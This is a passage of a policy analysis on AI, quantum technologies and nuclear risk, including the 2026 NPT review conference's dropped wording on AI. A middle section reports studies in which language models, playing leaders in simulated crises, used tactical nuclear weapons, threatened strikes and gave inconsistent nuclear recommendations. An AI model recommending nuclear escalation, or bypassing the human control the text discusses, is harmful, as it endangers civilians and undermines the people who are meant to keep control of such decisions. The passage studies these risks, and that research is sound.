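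None of this is unique to AI. When the General Assembly debated the subject in 2025, Switzerland's delegate objected that talk of malfunctions and intrusions confused general digital risks with those specific to AI, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). A false alarm in November 1979 supports the objection. Data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected nothing.

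That check worked because the satellites and radars were independent of the faulty computer. An AI model that combines all the sensor readings into one estimate could be more accurate than any single sensor, but officers who see only that estimate can't compare the sensors with one another. They would do better to see the separate readings alongside the AI's conclusion.

People can also give leaders bad information. Matt Korda of SIPRI warned in June that leaders in increasingly authoritarian nuclear-armed states may not get accurate data during a crisis. His warning was about those political systems, not AI. Software that reported directly to a leader might bypass frightened subordinates, unless they also controlled the data it received.

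### The fear that hidden forces can be found

Mobile missile launchers and submarines deter an attack because an enemy doesn't know where they are. AI can search satellite images and sonar recordings much faster than people can. If it made hidden forces easy to find, an attacker might hope to destroy them all, and their owner might feel pressure to use them first.

In a 2018 report that Saalman summarises, two Tsinghua University scholars argued that AI could be destabilising just by weakening confidence in a country's ability to retaliate, even if retaliation remained possible. They said Chinese and Russian planners already worried that American technology would let the United States track mobile launchers.

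Destroying every launcher would still be extremely hard. If a country had 100 launchers and an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, about ten would probably survive. Assuming independent results, the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 1 in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). But if the chance for each launcher rose to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all would be 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). The danger would therefore stay low for a long time as tracking improved, then rise steeply.

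Defenders can also adapt. The Tsinghua report suggests attacking the enemy's sensors, deceiving its algorithms and hardening silos. A 2024 paper published by Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors might expose submarines, and proposed studying mobile land-based missiles as a supplement. Chinese analysts feared that AI would expose mobile missiles. These views conflict about which weapons are easier to hide, but either fear is enough to justify building more missiles or preparing to respond faster. China's new silos and early-warning satellites fit this pattern, although there is no good evidence that AI was the main reason for them.

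Better surveillance could also calm a crisis. The same Tsinghua report argued that more efficient reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when governments distrust each other. Another Chinese academic, writing in 2022, thought AI could make early warning more reliable and help inspectors check arms control agreements. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. But a satellite that shows a rival is not preparing to attack also shows where its missiles are.

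### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, would do or recommend in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one.

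| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on few games. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against a copy of itself, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent means two games. In one it chose a final nuclear warning and in the other an expanded nuclear campaign, and both times the accident rule turned that choice into all-out war. Some passages of the paper nevertheless describe all-out war as the model's decision. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

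GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. This is consistent with the argument about time pressure, but the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a government about to fall, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

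*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler and much larger test. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions, and asked eight models each question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

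Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

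The most worrying result is how often a model gave different answers to the same escalation question. All five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the recommendation was nuclear in some runs and non-nuclear in others. A president who asked the software only once would not see this inconsistency.

The studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons, probably in large part because they were designed differently. Payne's models fought a rival over many turns in games that always produced a winner, while the benchmark's models answered one question at a time and had nothing to win. Neither study shows what a model would do inside a real command system, with its own instructions and data. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. They asked every question in English, although they cite research in which some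 models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The largest gap in this evidence is that neither study measured whether people would follow the models' advice. No government says it would let a language model order a launch, so the models could cause a nuclear war only by influencing people. The results are a good reason not to use these models to recommend nuclear options, but they are weak evidence that AI has already increased the risk of war.

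### What human control means

Governments agree that humans should control nuclear weapons, but not on what this means, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. A useful definition would have four conditions. A person controls the decision to use nuclear weapons if:

- nothing launches unless that person orders it;
- the person has evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's own conclusion;
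- there is enough time to weigh that evidence;
- a refusal actually stops the launch.

Keeping a "human in the loop" does not usually guarantee that the human has control. A president who approves a machine's recommendation within six minutes would be in the loop, but his control would depend on what else he had seen and heard. If warning officers had checked the radars separately and told him they disagreed with the software, six minutes might be enough, at least to refuse. If the software had merged the sensor data, judged the attack to be real and ranked the responses, he would be doing little more than approving its conclusions.

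By this standard, human control was already weak before AI. Presidents have always depended on other people's assessments and on plans written years earlier, and a false alarm in 1983 would have left them just as little time. AI could weaken human control further by hiding the evidence behind a recommendation, or strengthen it by presenting that evidence faster. A sensible rule would therefore cover the design of the whole system as well as the final order. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Kimball's proposals include independent audits, regular reports by military officials and automatic "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled steps towards escalation.

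A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. A government might therefore deliberately give up control to a machine that would respond automatically, which removes that doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne summarises their 2025 experiments with human respondents as showing that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But the survival of a government that relied on such a machine would also depend on the machine never having a false alarm.

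American policy also distinguishes between nuclear and conventional weapons. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a looser standard than human control, because nobody supervises a guided missile all the way to its target. Saalman notes that this complicates matters for weapons that can carry either type of warhead. China's DF-26 missile is one, and an enemy watching it being prepared for launch could not tell which standard, if any, its crew was following.

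### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first such statement the two countries had made together. It covers only the decision itself, not early warning, the analysis that leaders see or the options they receive. It has no means of verification, and one would be hard to design because software leaves no trace that a satellite could photograph. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to a vaguer promise of human control over "relevant weapon systems", without mentioning nuclear ones. That doesn't cancel the 2024 statement, but it makes China's position less clear.

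France, Britain and the United States have made a broader commitment to human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" seems to extend the commitment to early warning and intelligence, where AI is most likely to affect a decision. The three countries have not publicly explained how they apply this commitment.

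Mexico led an attempt to get all the nuclear-armed states to go further. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The resolution, which is not legally binding, also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that decide on nuclear use by themselves.

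None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. An earlier vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee had been almost the same, at 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. (Klare dates that vote to 6 November, but governments were already explaining their votes on 31 October.)

In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they voted against the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They had a point, since the resolution mentions benefits only for verifying and supporting disarmament and leaves out the possibility that AI could prevent a false alarm. Switzerland voted in favour but made a similar complaint, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.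 Still, this is a weak reason to vote against a text whose main demand is so close to what the three governments say they already do. They may have objected more to the request that they publish their policies and report on them.

Russia called the discussion premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet held it among themselves, RSIS reports. Their lack of progress weakens that argument. Pakistan argued that the resolution was too narrow because AI also creates nuclear risks outside NC3. It also thought the text did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they disclose. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the drafters had made the resolution much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

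The United States also voted against a general resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. It said the new text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Only Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi joined it in voting no, so on this subject the United States voted differently from Britain and France.

Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea are not on their list.

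## How quantum technologies bear on nuclear weapons

Guterres named quantum computing in April, but the most dramatic nuclear claim about quantum technology, that it could expose hidden missile submarines, concerns sensors. Krelina (2025), in *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, a primer for SIPRI, distinguishes three technologies that work by controlling single atoms, electrons or particles of light:

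- Quantum computing uses them for calculation. The nuclear worry is that a rival could break the encryption that protects military secrets and messages.
- Quantum sensing uses them to measure magnetic fields, gravity and time very precisely. The worry is that a rival could find submarines meant to survive a first strike.
- Quantum communication uses them to share encryption keys in a way that reveals eavesdropping. It is mainly a defence.

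Krelina judged sensors to be closer to military use than computers.

### How a quantum computer could break encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers communicate privately even if they have never shared a secret. In RSA, a common version, the key's owner multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. For RSA-2048, whose product has 617 digits, the best known attack with ordinary computers would take about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

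In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a faster method for quantum computers. It works like this for the number 15:

1. Choose a smaller number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. They run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length 4.
3. Raise 7 to half that length, which gives 7² = 49.
4. Take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5. These are the primes.

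Sometimes the chosen number doesn't work and the computer has to try another. Ordinary computers can't feasibly do the second step when the product is large, because the length of the pattern can be a number with hundreds of digits. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1, so it can process a huge number of powers together. It can't read out all the answers, but it can make them interfere, as waves do, so that a measurement probably reveals the length of the pattern. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main public-key system.

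### What nuclear communications depend on

The Observer Research Foundation's *Nuclear security at risk* warned that quantum computing could "spell disaster" for the encryption protecting nuclear command and control. Governments keep the details of these systems secret, but launch orders probably depend much less on public-key encryption than the warning suggests. Officials produce the codes that authenticate an American president's order and distribute them in advance, so a quantum computer that can factor large numbers would not reveal them.

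Armed forces also encrypt messages with secret keys that the sender and receiver already share. The best known quantum attack on such a key reduces the number of guesses needed to roughly its square root. Breaking a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is too many to be feasible.

Public-key methods are more likely to matter in the surrounding networks, where computers use them to exchange keys, identify each other and check that software updates are genuine. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) called one resulting danger "trust now, exploit later". An attacker who could forge a digital signature might get a radar or communications terminal to accept malicious software, though the attacker would still have to get the software into an isolated network. The software could then feed commanders false data, which in a crisis would be more dangerous than reading their messages.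 A quantum computer would not help an enemy block a launch order, which the enemy would do with jamming, ordinary cyberattacks or bombs.

The more immediate problem is that spies can copy encrypted traffic today and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Nuclear secrets stay useful for decades, and a warhead design from the 1980s could still help a country build its first bomb. If an agency finishes changing its encryption in 2030, and what it sends until then stays sensitive for 30 years, a code-breaking machine built before 2060 would expose information that is still sensitive. That could help nuclear weapons spread or reveal war plans and submarine patrol patterns, though it would not give anyone control of a weapon.

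### How large a machine it would take

Qubits are fragile, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into each error-corrected "logical" qubit. The estimated number of physical qubits required has fallen quickly.

| Estimate | Encryption broken | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
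| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| 2026, "Pinnacle" design | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
| October 2026, "cat" qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The last figure comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026). Most of these researchers work for Alice & Bob, a French company developing cat qubits. Cat qubits suppress one of the two main types of error, and the estimate assumes that this type occurs in a qubit only about once a century. No laboratory has measured a rate close to that low. If the error occurred about once an hour, the machine would need roughly 45,000 qubits. Another group's design, using individual atoms, needs as few as 10,000 qubits, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026).

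A design with fewer qubits isn't necessarily easier to build. In Pinnacle, each qubit has to connect to ten others. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore concluded that a machine with half a million qubits and simpler wiring was probably the more feasible way to break elliptic-curve keys.

Existing quantum computers are far too small and make too many errors to break RSA-2048 encryption. In July 2025 Krelina put the largest superconducting systems at hundreds of reliable qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues note that breaking the encryption takes billions of error-free logical operations, while a machine without error correction can perform thousands.

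Some experts doubt that anyone will ever build such a machine. Recht (2026) pointed out in *Cryptopocalypse* that no quantum computer has genuinely factored a number larger than 15. In 2026 a group reported factoring 21, but only by designing its circuit around the answer. These results show how little the machines can do now, but they are a poor guide to when the machines will improve, because a computer that corrected its own errors well could move quickly from factoring tiny numbers to factoring very large ones. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a better milestone, a related problem with 512-bit numbers that would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. If a laboratory solved that problem, RSA-2048 would probably not be safe for much longer.

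A quantum computer that can break today's public-key encryption seems plausible in the 2030s but far from certain. Governments have reason to act before they know the date, because replacing the encryption takes years and spies may already be storing messages to decrypt later.

### Replacing the encryption

The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that Shor's method doesn't solve. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 moved the American government's deadline for the change from 2035 to 2030, and that new national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

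The main new standards use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by its AI, that solves some lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that some of the main post-quantum systems were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", although the attack would be impractical even on a large quantum computer.

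In the CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers calculated that the lattice attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of the two main new standards. By comparison, each run of the cat-qubit attack on RSA-2048 takes about 2³⁰ of its most resource-intensive operations. Switching from RSA to the new standards is therefore still a large improvement. However, the CIRG expects the lattice attack to get better and recommends combining methods based on different mathematics so that one discovery doesn't break everything.

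Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations already using the new encryption standards to change nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. On 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its algorithm, NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move away from the old encryption. The two recommendations are compatible because most national security systems have yet to adopt the new standards.

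The NSA's warning about hardware matters most for nuclear forces. Some equipment checks its software with methods built into its chips, which may be impossible to update later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Primer The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026) describes how the United States is replacing much of its nuclear communications network. Submarines and missiles serve for decades, so equipment built now with poorly chosen encryption could still be in use after that encryption can be broken.

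Quantum communication offers another defence. Two stations can build a shared key from single particles of light, and an eavesdropper who measures the particles detectably disturbs them. Krelina found that China and the European Union lead in deploying such networks. The networks could protect links between fixed command centres, but they need special equipment, don't prove who is at the other end and can't stop an enemy from cutting the cable. The NSA has long advised against using them for national security systems.

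### Finding submarines by their magnetism

CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* made the strongest claim about quantum sensors, predicting that they would "radically change both conventional and nuclear warfare" and could nullify weapons that depend on stealth.

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and navies have used this to hunt submarines since the Second World War. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance:

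signal ∝ 1 ÷ distance³

The signal weakens with the cube of distance, so at ten times the distance it is a thousandth as strong. A detector that can sense a field ten times weaker therefore has only about 2.15 times the range (∛10 ≈ 2.15), and ten times the range requires a detector a thousand times more sensitive.

*Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025) examines a detector that the US Navy is fitting to helicopters. The detector is already a quantum sensor, since it measures the magnetic behaviour of helium atoms. Its manufacturer claims a range of 1,200 metres. American Trident missiles can fly about 12,000 kilometres, so a submarine carrying them could hit Beijing from most of the Pacific or Indian Ocean.

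Suppose an enemy had narrowed the search to 10 million square kilometres, about the area of Canada, and could keep 100 aircraft flying over it continuously at 400 kilometres an hour.

| Detector | Range | Area searched per aircraft per hour | Time to search everything once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present claim | 1.2 km | 960 km² | over 4 days |
| 10 times as sensitive | 2.6 km | about 2,070 km² | 2 days |
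| 1,000 times as sensitive | 12 km | 9,600 km² | about 10 hours |

In four days a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could travel about 1,000 kilometres, often into water the aircraft had already searched. A detector a thousand times more sensitive would be a real threat, but it would also have to separate the submarine from natural magnetic noise. Coy notes that sensitivity is not the only limit and concludes that quantum magnetometers are unlikely to destabilise nuclear deterrence.

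Warrior Maven's *Could this technology make stealth submarines obsolete* quotes a more optimistic estimate, that a superconducting magnetometer could detect a submarine from 6 kilometres away. The signal at that distance would be 125 times weaker than at 1,200 metres. Even if the estimate is right, 6 kilometres is tiny compared with the size of an ocean.

Satellites would avoid the need for aircraft, but at an altitude of 400 kilometres the magnetic signal would be about 37 million times weaker than at 1,200 metres. Krelina told Army Technology that a quantum sensor in orbit might be sensitive enough to detect a submarine but could not locate it precisely. The cube law makes even detection doubtful for a magnetic sensor. Krelina also thought gravity sensors were better suited to finding minerals. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so it barely changes the pull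 of gravity at a distance.

### Trials, and which submarines are most exposed

China has claimed progress with a drone-carried magnetic sensor and with a method for tracking the faint magnetic traces of a submarine's wake. 19FortyFive's *China’s Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare* described both as emerging tools that don't make missile submarines obsolete. According to the National Security Journal, the drone's rubidium sensor would be as sensitive as the detector NATO allies already use and would cost much less.

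The lower cost may matter more than greater sensitivity would. Ten times as many drones can search ten times the area in an hour, while making a sensor ten times as sensitive only doubles the area it can search. Cheap drones would also be useful once sonar had narrowed the search. At the rate in the table, one aircraft with a present-day detector could cover 1,000 square kilometres in about an hour.

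Submarines are also easier to find where they have to pass through narrow or shallow water. About 21 seabed sensors, each with a range of 1.2 kilometres, would cover a strait 50 kilometres wide, which is affordable, and Australian researchers have worked on magnetic sensors for the seabed. Such sensors are a bigger problem for China, whose submarines must cross shallow seas and gaps between islands to reach the open Pacific. Britain and France are vulnerable for a different reason. Each may have only one missile submarine on patrol, and losing it would remove the country's whole missile force at sea.

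Quantum sensors could therefore make some coastal waters and straits more dangerous for submarines within the next decade. The claim that they will expose submarines throughout the open ocean is weak for that period and speculative after it. *Quantum technology and submarine near-invulnerability* (Kubiak, 2020) also rated their near-term potential against submarines as relatively low, and the physics hasn't changed since.

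The same technology could help submarines hide. Quantum motion sensors may let a crew navigate for longer without satellite signals, so the submarine would have less reason to come near the surface. But a missile is also more accurate when the crew knows the launch position more precisely, and a rival might see that as a threat to its silos.

### Fear before the breakthrough

A government might react to fears that quantum sensors can find its submarines, even if no such sensors exist. Submarines take many years to build and serve for decades, so planners must guess what a rival will be able to detect in the 2050s. Military laboratories also work in secret, and a country can't easily prove that it has made no breakthrough. If leaders came to doubt that their submarines could stay hidden, they might build more missiles on land or prepare to launch them sooner, much as they might in response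 to AI-assisted tracking. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* argued that sensors won't threaten deterrence as long as realistic expectations guide the research, but that perceptions can also be destabilising.

Something similar happened with encryption in November 2026. Recht recounts that a rumour spread online on the 27th that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, and that Elon Musk endorsed it two days later. The actual discovery, published the next day, was the impractical lattice attack. Nobody has reported any effect on nuclear forces, but a false rumour like this could do more harm in a crisis if it made commanders distrust their own communications.

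This supports Guterres's warning better than anything quantum machines can do now. So far, though, governments seem to trust their submarines. The United States is building a new class of missile submarine, and China plans to give more of its nuclear mission to its future Type 096. Kubiak's concern about crises is harder to dismiss. If a country found even one of a rival's submarines by luck, the rival might assume that the rest were exposed too.

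### Possible help for verification

More sensitive instruments could also help inspectors. The UN's disarmament research institute thinks quantum sensors could improve the detection of nuclear material (UNIDIR, 2024). This would help inspectors check whether a container holds a warhead, provided the measurement didn't also reveal the warhead's design.

Gravity sensors might help detect the large underground cavities that can muffle a nuclear test. A cavity 40 metres across and 300 metres down in hard rock would reduce gravity at the surface by about seven parts in a billion, which is close to the limit of today's portable instruments. But inspectors would have to take the sensor to the right site, and the test-ban treaty can't give them access until it enters into force.

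## What the review conference did with the warning

The NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an outcome document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had failed in the same way, but never before had three failed in a row. By the end, the draft no longer mentioned human control of nuclear weapons and included only modest requests on disarmament, so even if governments had adopted it, Guterres would have received only a small part of what he had requested.

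### Five drafts in sixteen days

Do Hung Viet, the conference's president, deliberately circulated his first draft as early as the second week, on 6 May. Hassan Elbahtimy, a specialist on the treaty who followed the talks in New York, noted in *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026) that delegates in 2022 did not see a comparable draft until the final week. Viet's 13-page draft had 16 introductory paragraphs and 91 operative ones, which state what the conference decides or calls for. He wanted the three committees to refine it, but delegations proposed their national positions as amendments, and the committees finished without agreeing on any recommendations. A 14-page second draft followed on 13 May and a third on 17 May.

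The next day Viet invited comments on the third draft one paragraph at a time. After two full sessions, delegates had not finished the introduction. Elbahtimy thinks this method was bound to fail, because governments give way on one subject in return for gains on another, and they can't do that while discussing a single paragraph. On 19 May Viet moved the talks into private sessions, so outsiders know much more about what changed in the last two drafts than about who asked for the changes.

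The fourth draft, issued early on 21 May, had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93. Viet asked governments to stop trying to improve it and to decide whether they could accept it as a whole, according to *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8* (2026), a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. He issued the fifth and last draft, which was eight pages long, at midnight as the final day began.

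| Subject | First draft, 6 May | Last draft, 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Concern about its weapons programmes | Nothing |
| Nuclear sharing | Concern about possible new arrangements | Nothing |
| Ukraine's nuclear plants | Grave concern about their safety | Only general wording on attacks against nuclear plants |
| New START | Regret at its expiry and a call for talks on a successor | Nothing |
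| No first use of nuclear weapons | Included | Nothing |
| Test-ban treaty | Support | Support, with a call for nuclear-weapon states to ratify |
| Iran | Criticism of Iran, and concern about attacks on its facilities | One disputed paragraph, without the attacks |

The cuts suited different governments. Flatoff and Kimball report that Viet dropped the references to North Korea and to Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation, in the final round, apparently because Russia objected. By then the text on Zaporizhzhia only recalled the IAEA's five principles for protecting the plant, such as not attacking it or storing heavy weapons there. South Korea's delegate regretted that the document could not convey "even a simple message" about North Korea.

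On 13 May, Viet softened the paragraph on nuclear sharing to say that the conference "notes ongoing discussion" of the subject. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, several NATO governments still objected, and some wanted the document to credit nuclear sharing with preventing proliferation.

### The wording on testing

Support for the test-ban treaty survived despite American opposition. On 8 May a US delegate called several elements of the testing paragraphs "problematic" and asked the conference to focus on detecting very small tests instead of bringing the treaty into force. The United States also wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to clarify what their pauses on testing cover, and proposed that they form a working group. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reported that several important delegations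 found this approach troubling. It suggested that other members would not want five governments to reinterpret a ban that was meant to cover tests of any size.

The last draft stressed the need for the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, called on them to maintain their testing moratoriums, and praised the treaty's monitoring network. But it dropped the earlier references to low-yield and subcritical testing, the subjects on which the great powers distrust each other most.

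After the text failed, the American delegate said his government had been ready to join a consensus on it. Joining would have meant accepting a call to ratify a treaty that the United States had said in 2025 it was not pursuing. The delegate may have been sincere, but by then his statement did not commit his government to anything.

### Promises with conditions

Guterres had asked states to keep their promises without conditions. The last draft reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, which was a gain for the non-nuclear states because the United States had objected to similar wording at a preparatory meeting in 2019.

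But the draft was weaker on disarmament than the treaty itself. Article VI requires members to pursue negotiations, while the draft called for "constructive dialogue" that acknowledged each side's "security interests and concerns" and "could facilitate future arms control discussions". France and Russia had resisted more urgent language because it would "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context", though Guterres wanted governments to drop this sort of condition.

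Guterres had also asked for measures to prevent nuclear war. The draft of 17 May urged the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on such measures, for example keeping weapons at the lowest feasible alert level and exchanging data. Four days later, as Elbahtimy showed in *One Day To Go* (2026), the text asked the five only to "explore voluntary measures". To partly compensate, Viet moved the sentence that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" to the first operative paragraph.

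In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), Kimball accused the five nuclear-weapon states of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against other members. He gave no examples, but the drafts show that the five got much of what they wanted. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained afterwards that the non-nuclear states had been the flexible ones.

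The draft of 21 May contained one substantial reform. Each nuclear-weapon state would have had a session on its national report at every review conference, with UN officials collecting questions from other members in advance. Viet weakened the plan overnight. The last draft limited it to the next review cycle, dropped the phrase "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary". In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) interprets "private plenary" as probably excluding campaigners and international organisations.

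Even the weaker version would have let other members discuss the five governments' reports with them in person. On the last evening, the United States proposed saving this version by adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Russia rejected the idea, and China's delegate said that members could not pick out part of a package. His objection had some merit, since some governments had given up wording on disarmament as part of the wider bargain. But rejecting the proposal also meant that none of the five had to accept the new sessions.

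### The paragraph on Iran

The first draft criticised Iran by name over its safeguards obligations and noted "grave concerns" about the attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran objected to the criticism, and the United States objected to the mention of the attacks. On 13 May Viet removed the reference to the attacks and added language supporting a diplomatic solution. Iran still rejected a text that referred to "concerns regarding Iran's nuclear programme".

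By 21 May the draft had also lost its reference to a diplomatic solution, and the paragraph ended with a new statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elbahtimy thought that day that this might be a workable middle ground, because it stopped short of the explicit condemnation that some Western and Gulf delegations wanted. In the last draft, where it became paragraph 15, it was the only paragraph with square brackets. Viet put them around the whole paragraph, which usually means that negotiators have not agreed on the text.

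Taken literally, the sentence adds little to the ban in Article II, except that "never" would still apply if Iran left the treaty. The main problem was probably that it singled out Iran, rather than its legal meaning. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks, as an earlier version had.

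Both governments had a reasonable argument. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and leaving this out of the treaty review would have meant ignoring the most serious current case. Iran could point out that Viet had removed mentions of North Korea, which has built nuclear weapons, and of the bombing of Iran's own safeguarded plants.

### Why Viet never put the text to a decision

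When the conference resumed at about five o'clock on the last evening, Viet, its president, announced that he would not formally table a draft, which would have made any government that opposed it say so in public. "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus", he told reporters, adding that he wanted to remain neutral.

If he had put forward the text with the sentence on Iran, Iran would have had to block it. If he had left the sentence out, the United States probably would have blocked it. His choice of version would therefore have determined which country took the blame. A vote was also impractical, because the draft rules required a 48-hour delay and the conference was due to end that day.

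The American delegate blamed Iran, saying it had held the other members "hostage", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Iran's delegate replied that the attack on 28 February had killed 168 students in their classrooms, and accused the United States, Britain and France of violating their duty to disarm.

It is unclear whether the document would have passed without paragraph 15. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, noted how quickly people blamed the failure on that paragraph. France had said on 15 May that it could not accept any reference to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the last draft still contained one. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) reported that many delegations also criticised the text in their closing remarks.

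But governments often complain about a text and then let it pass, and only the Iran paragraph was still in brackets. That paragraph was probably the decisive obstacle on the day. This is impossible to confirm, because Viet's decision meant that no government had to say whether it would object.

### What happened to the wording on AI

For the first two weeks of drafting, the language on artificial intelligence was getting stronger.

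| Draft | Wording on new technologies |
|---|---|
| 6 May | Keep human control over nuclear weapons; reduce risks from emerging technologies, including interference with command and control |
| 13 May | Names "in particular artificial intelligence" among those technologies |
| 17 May | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control"; reduce risks from AI |
| 21 May | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
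| 22 May | The same general reference to discussions |

Several governments had said the first draft did too little about AI in nuclear command systems. Some wanted it to require human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, not just over the weapons themselves. Viet responded by adding a reference to AI on 13 May, but by 21 May he had removed the references to both AI and human control.

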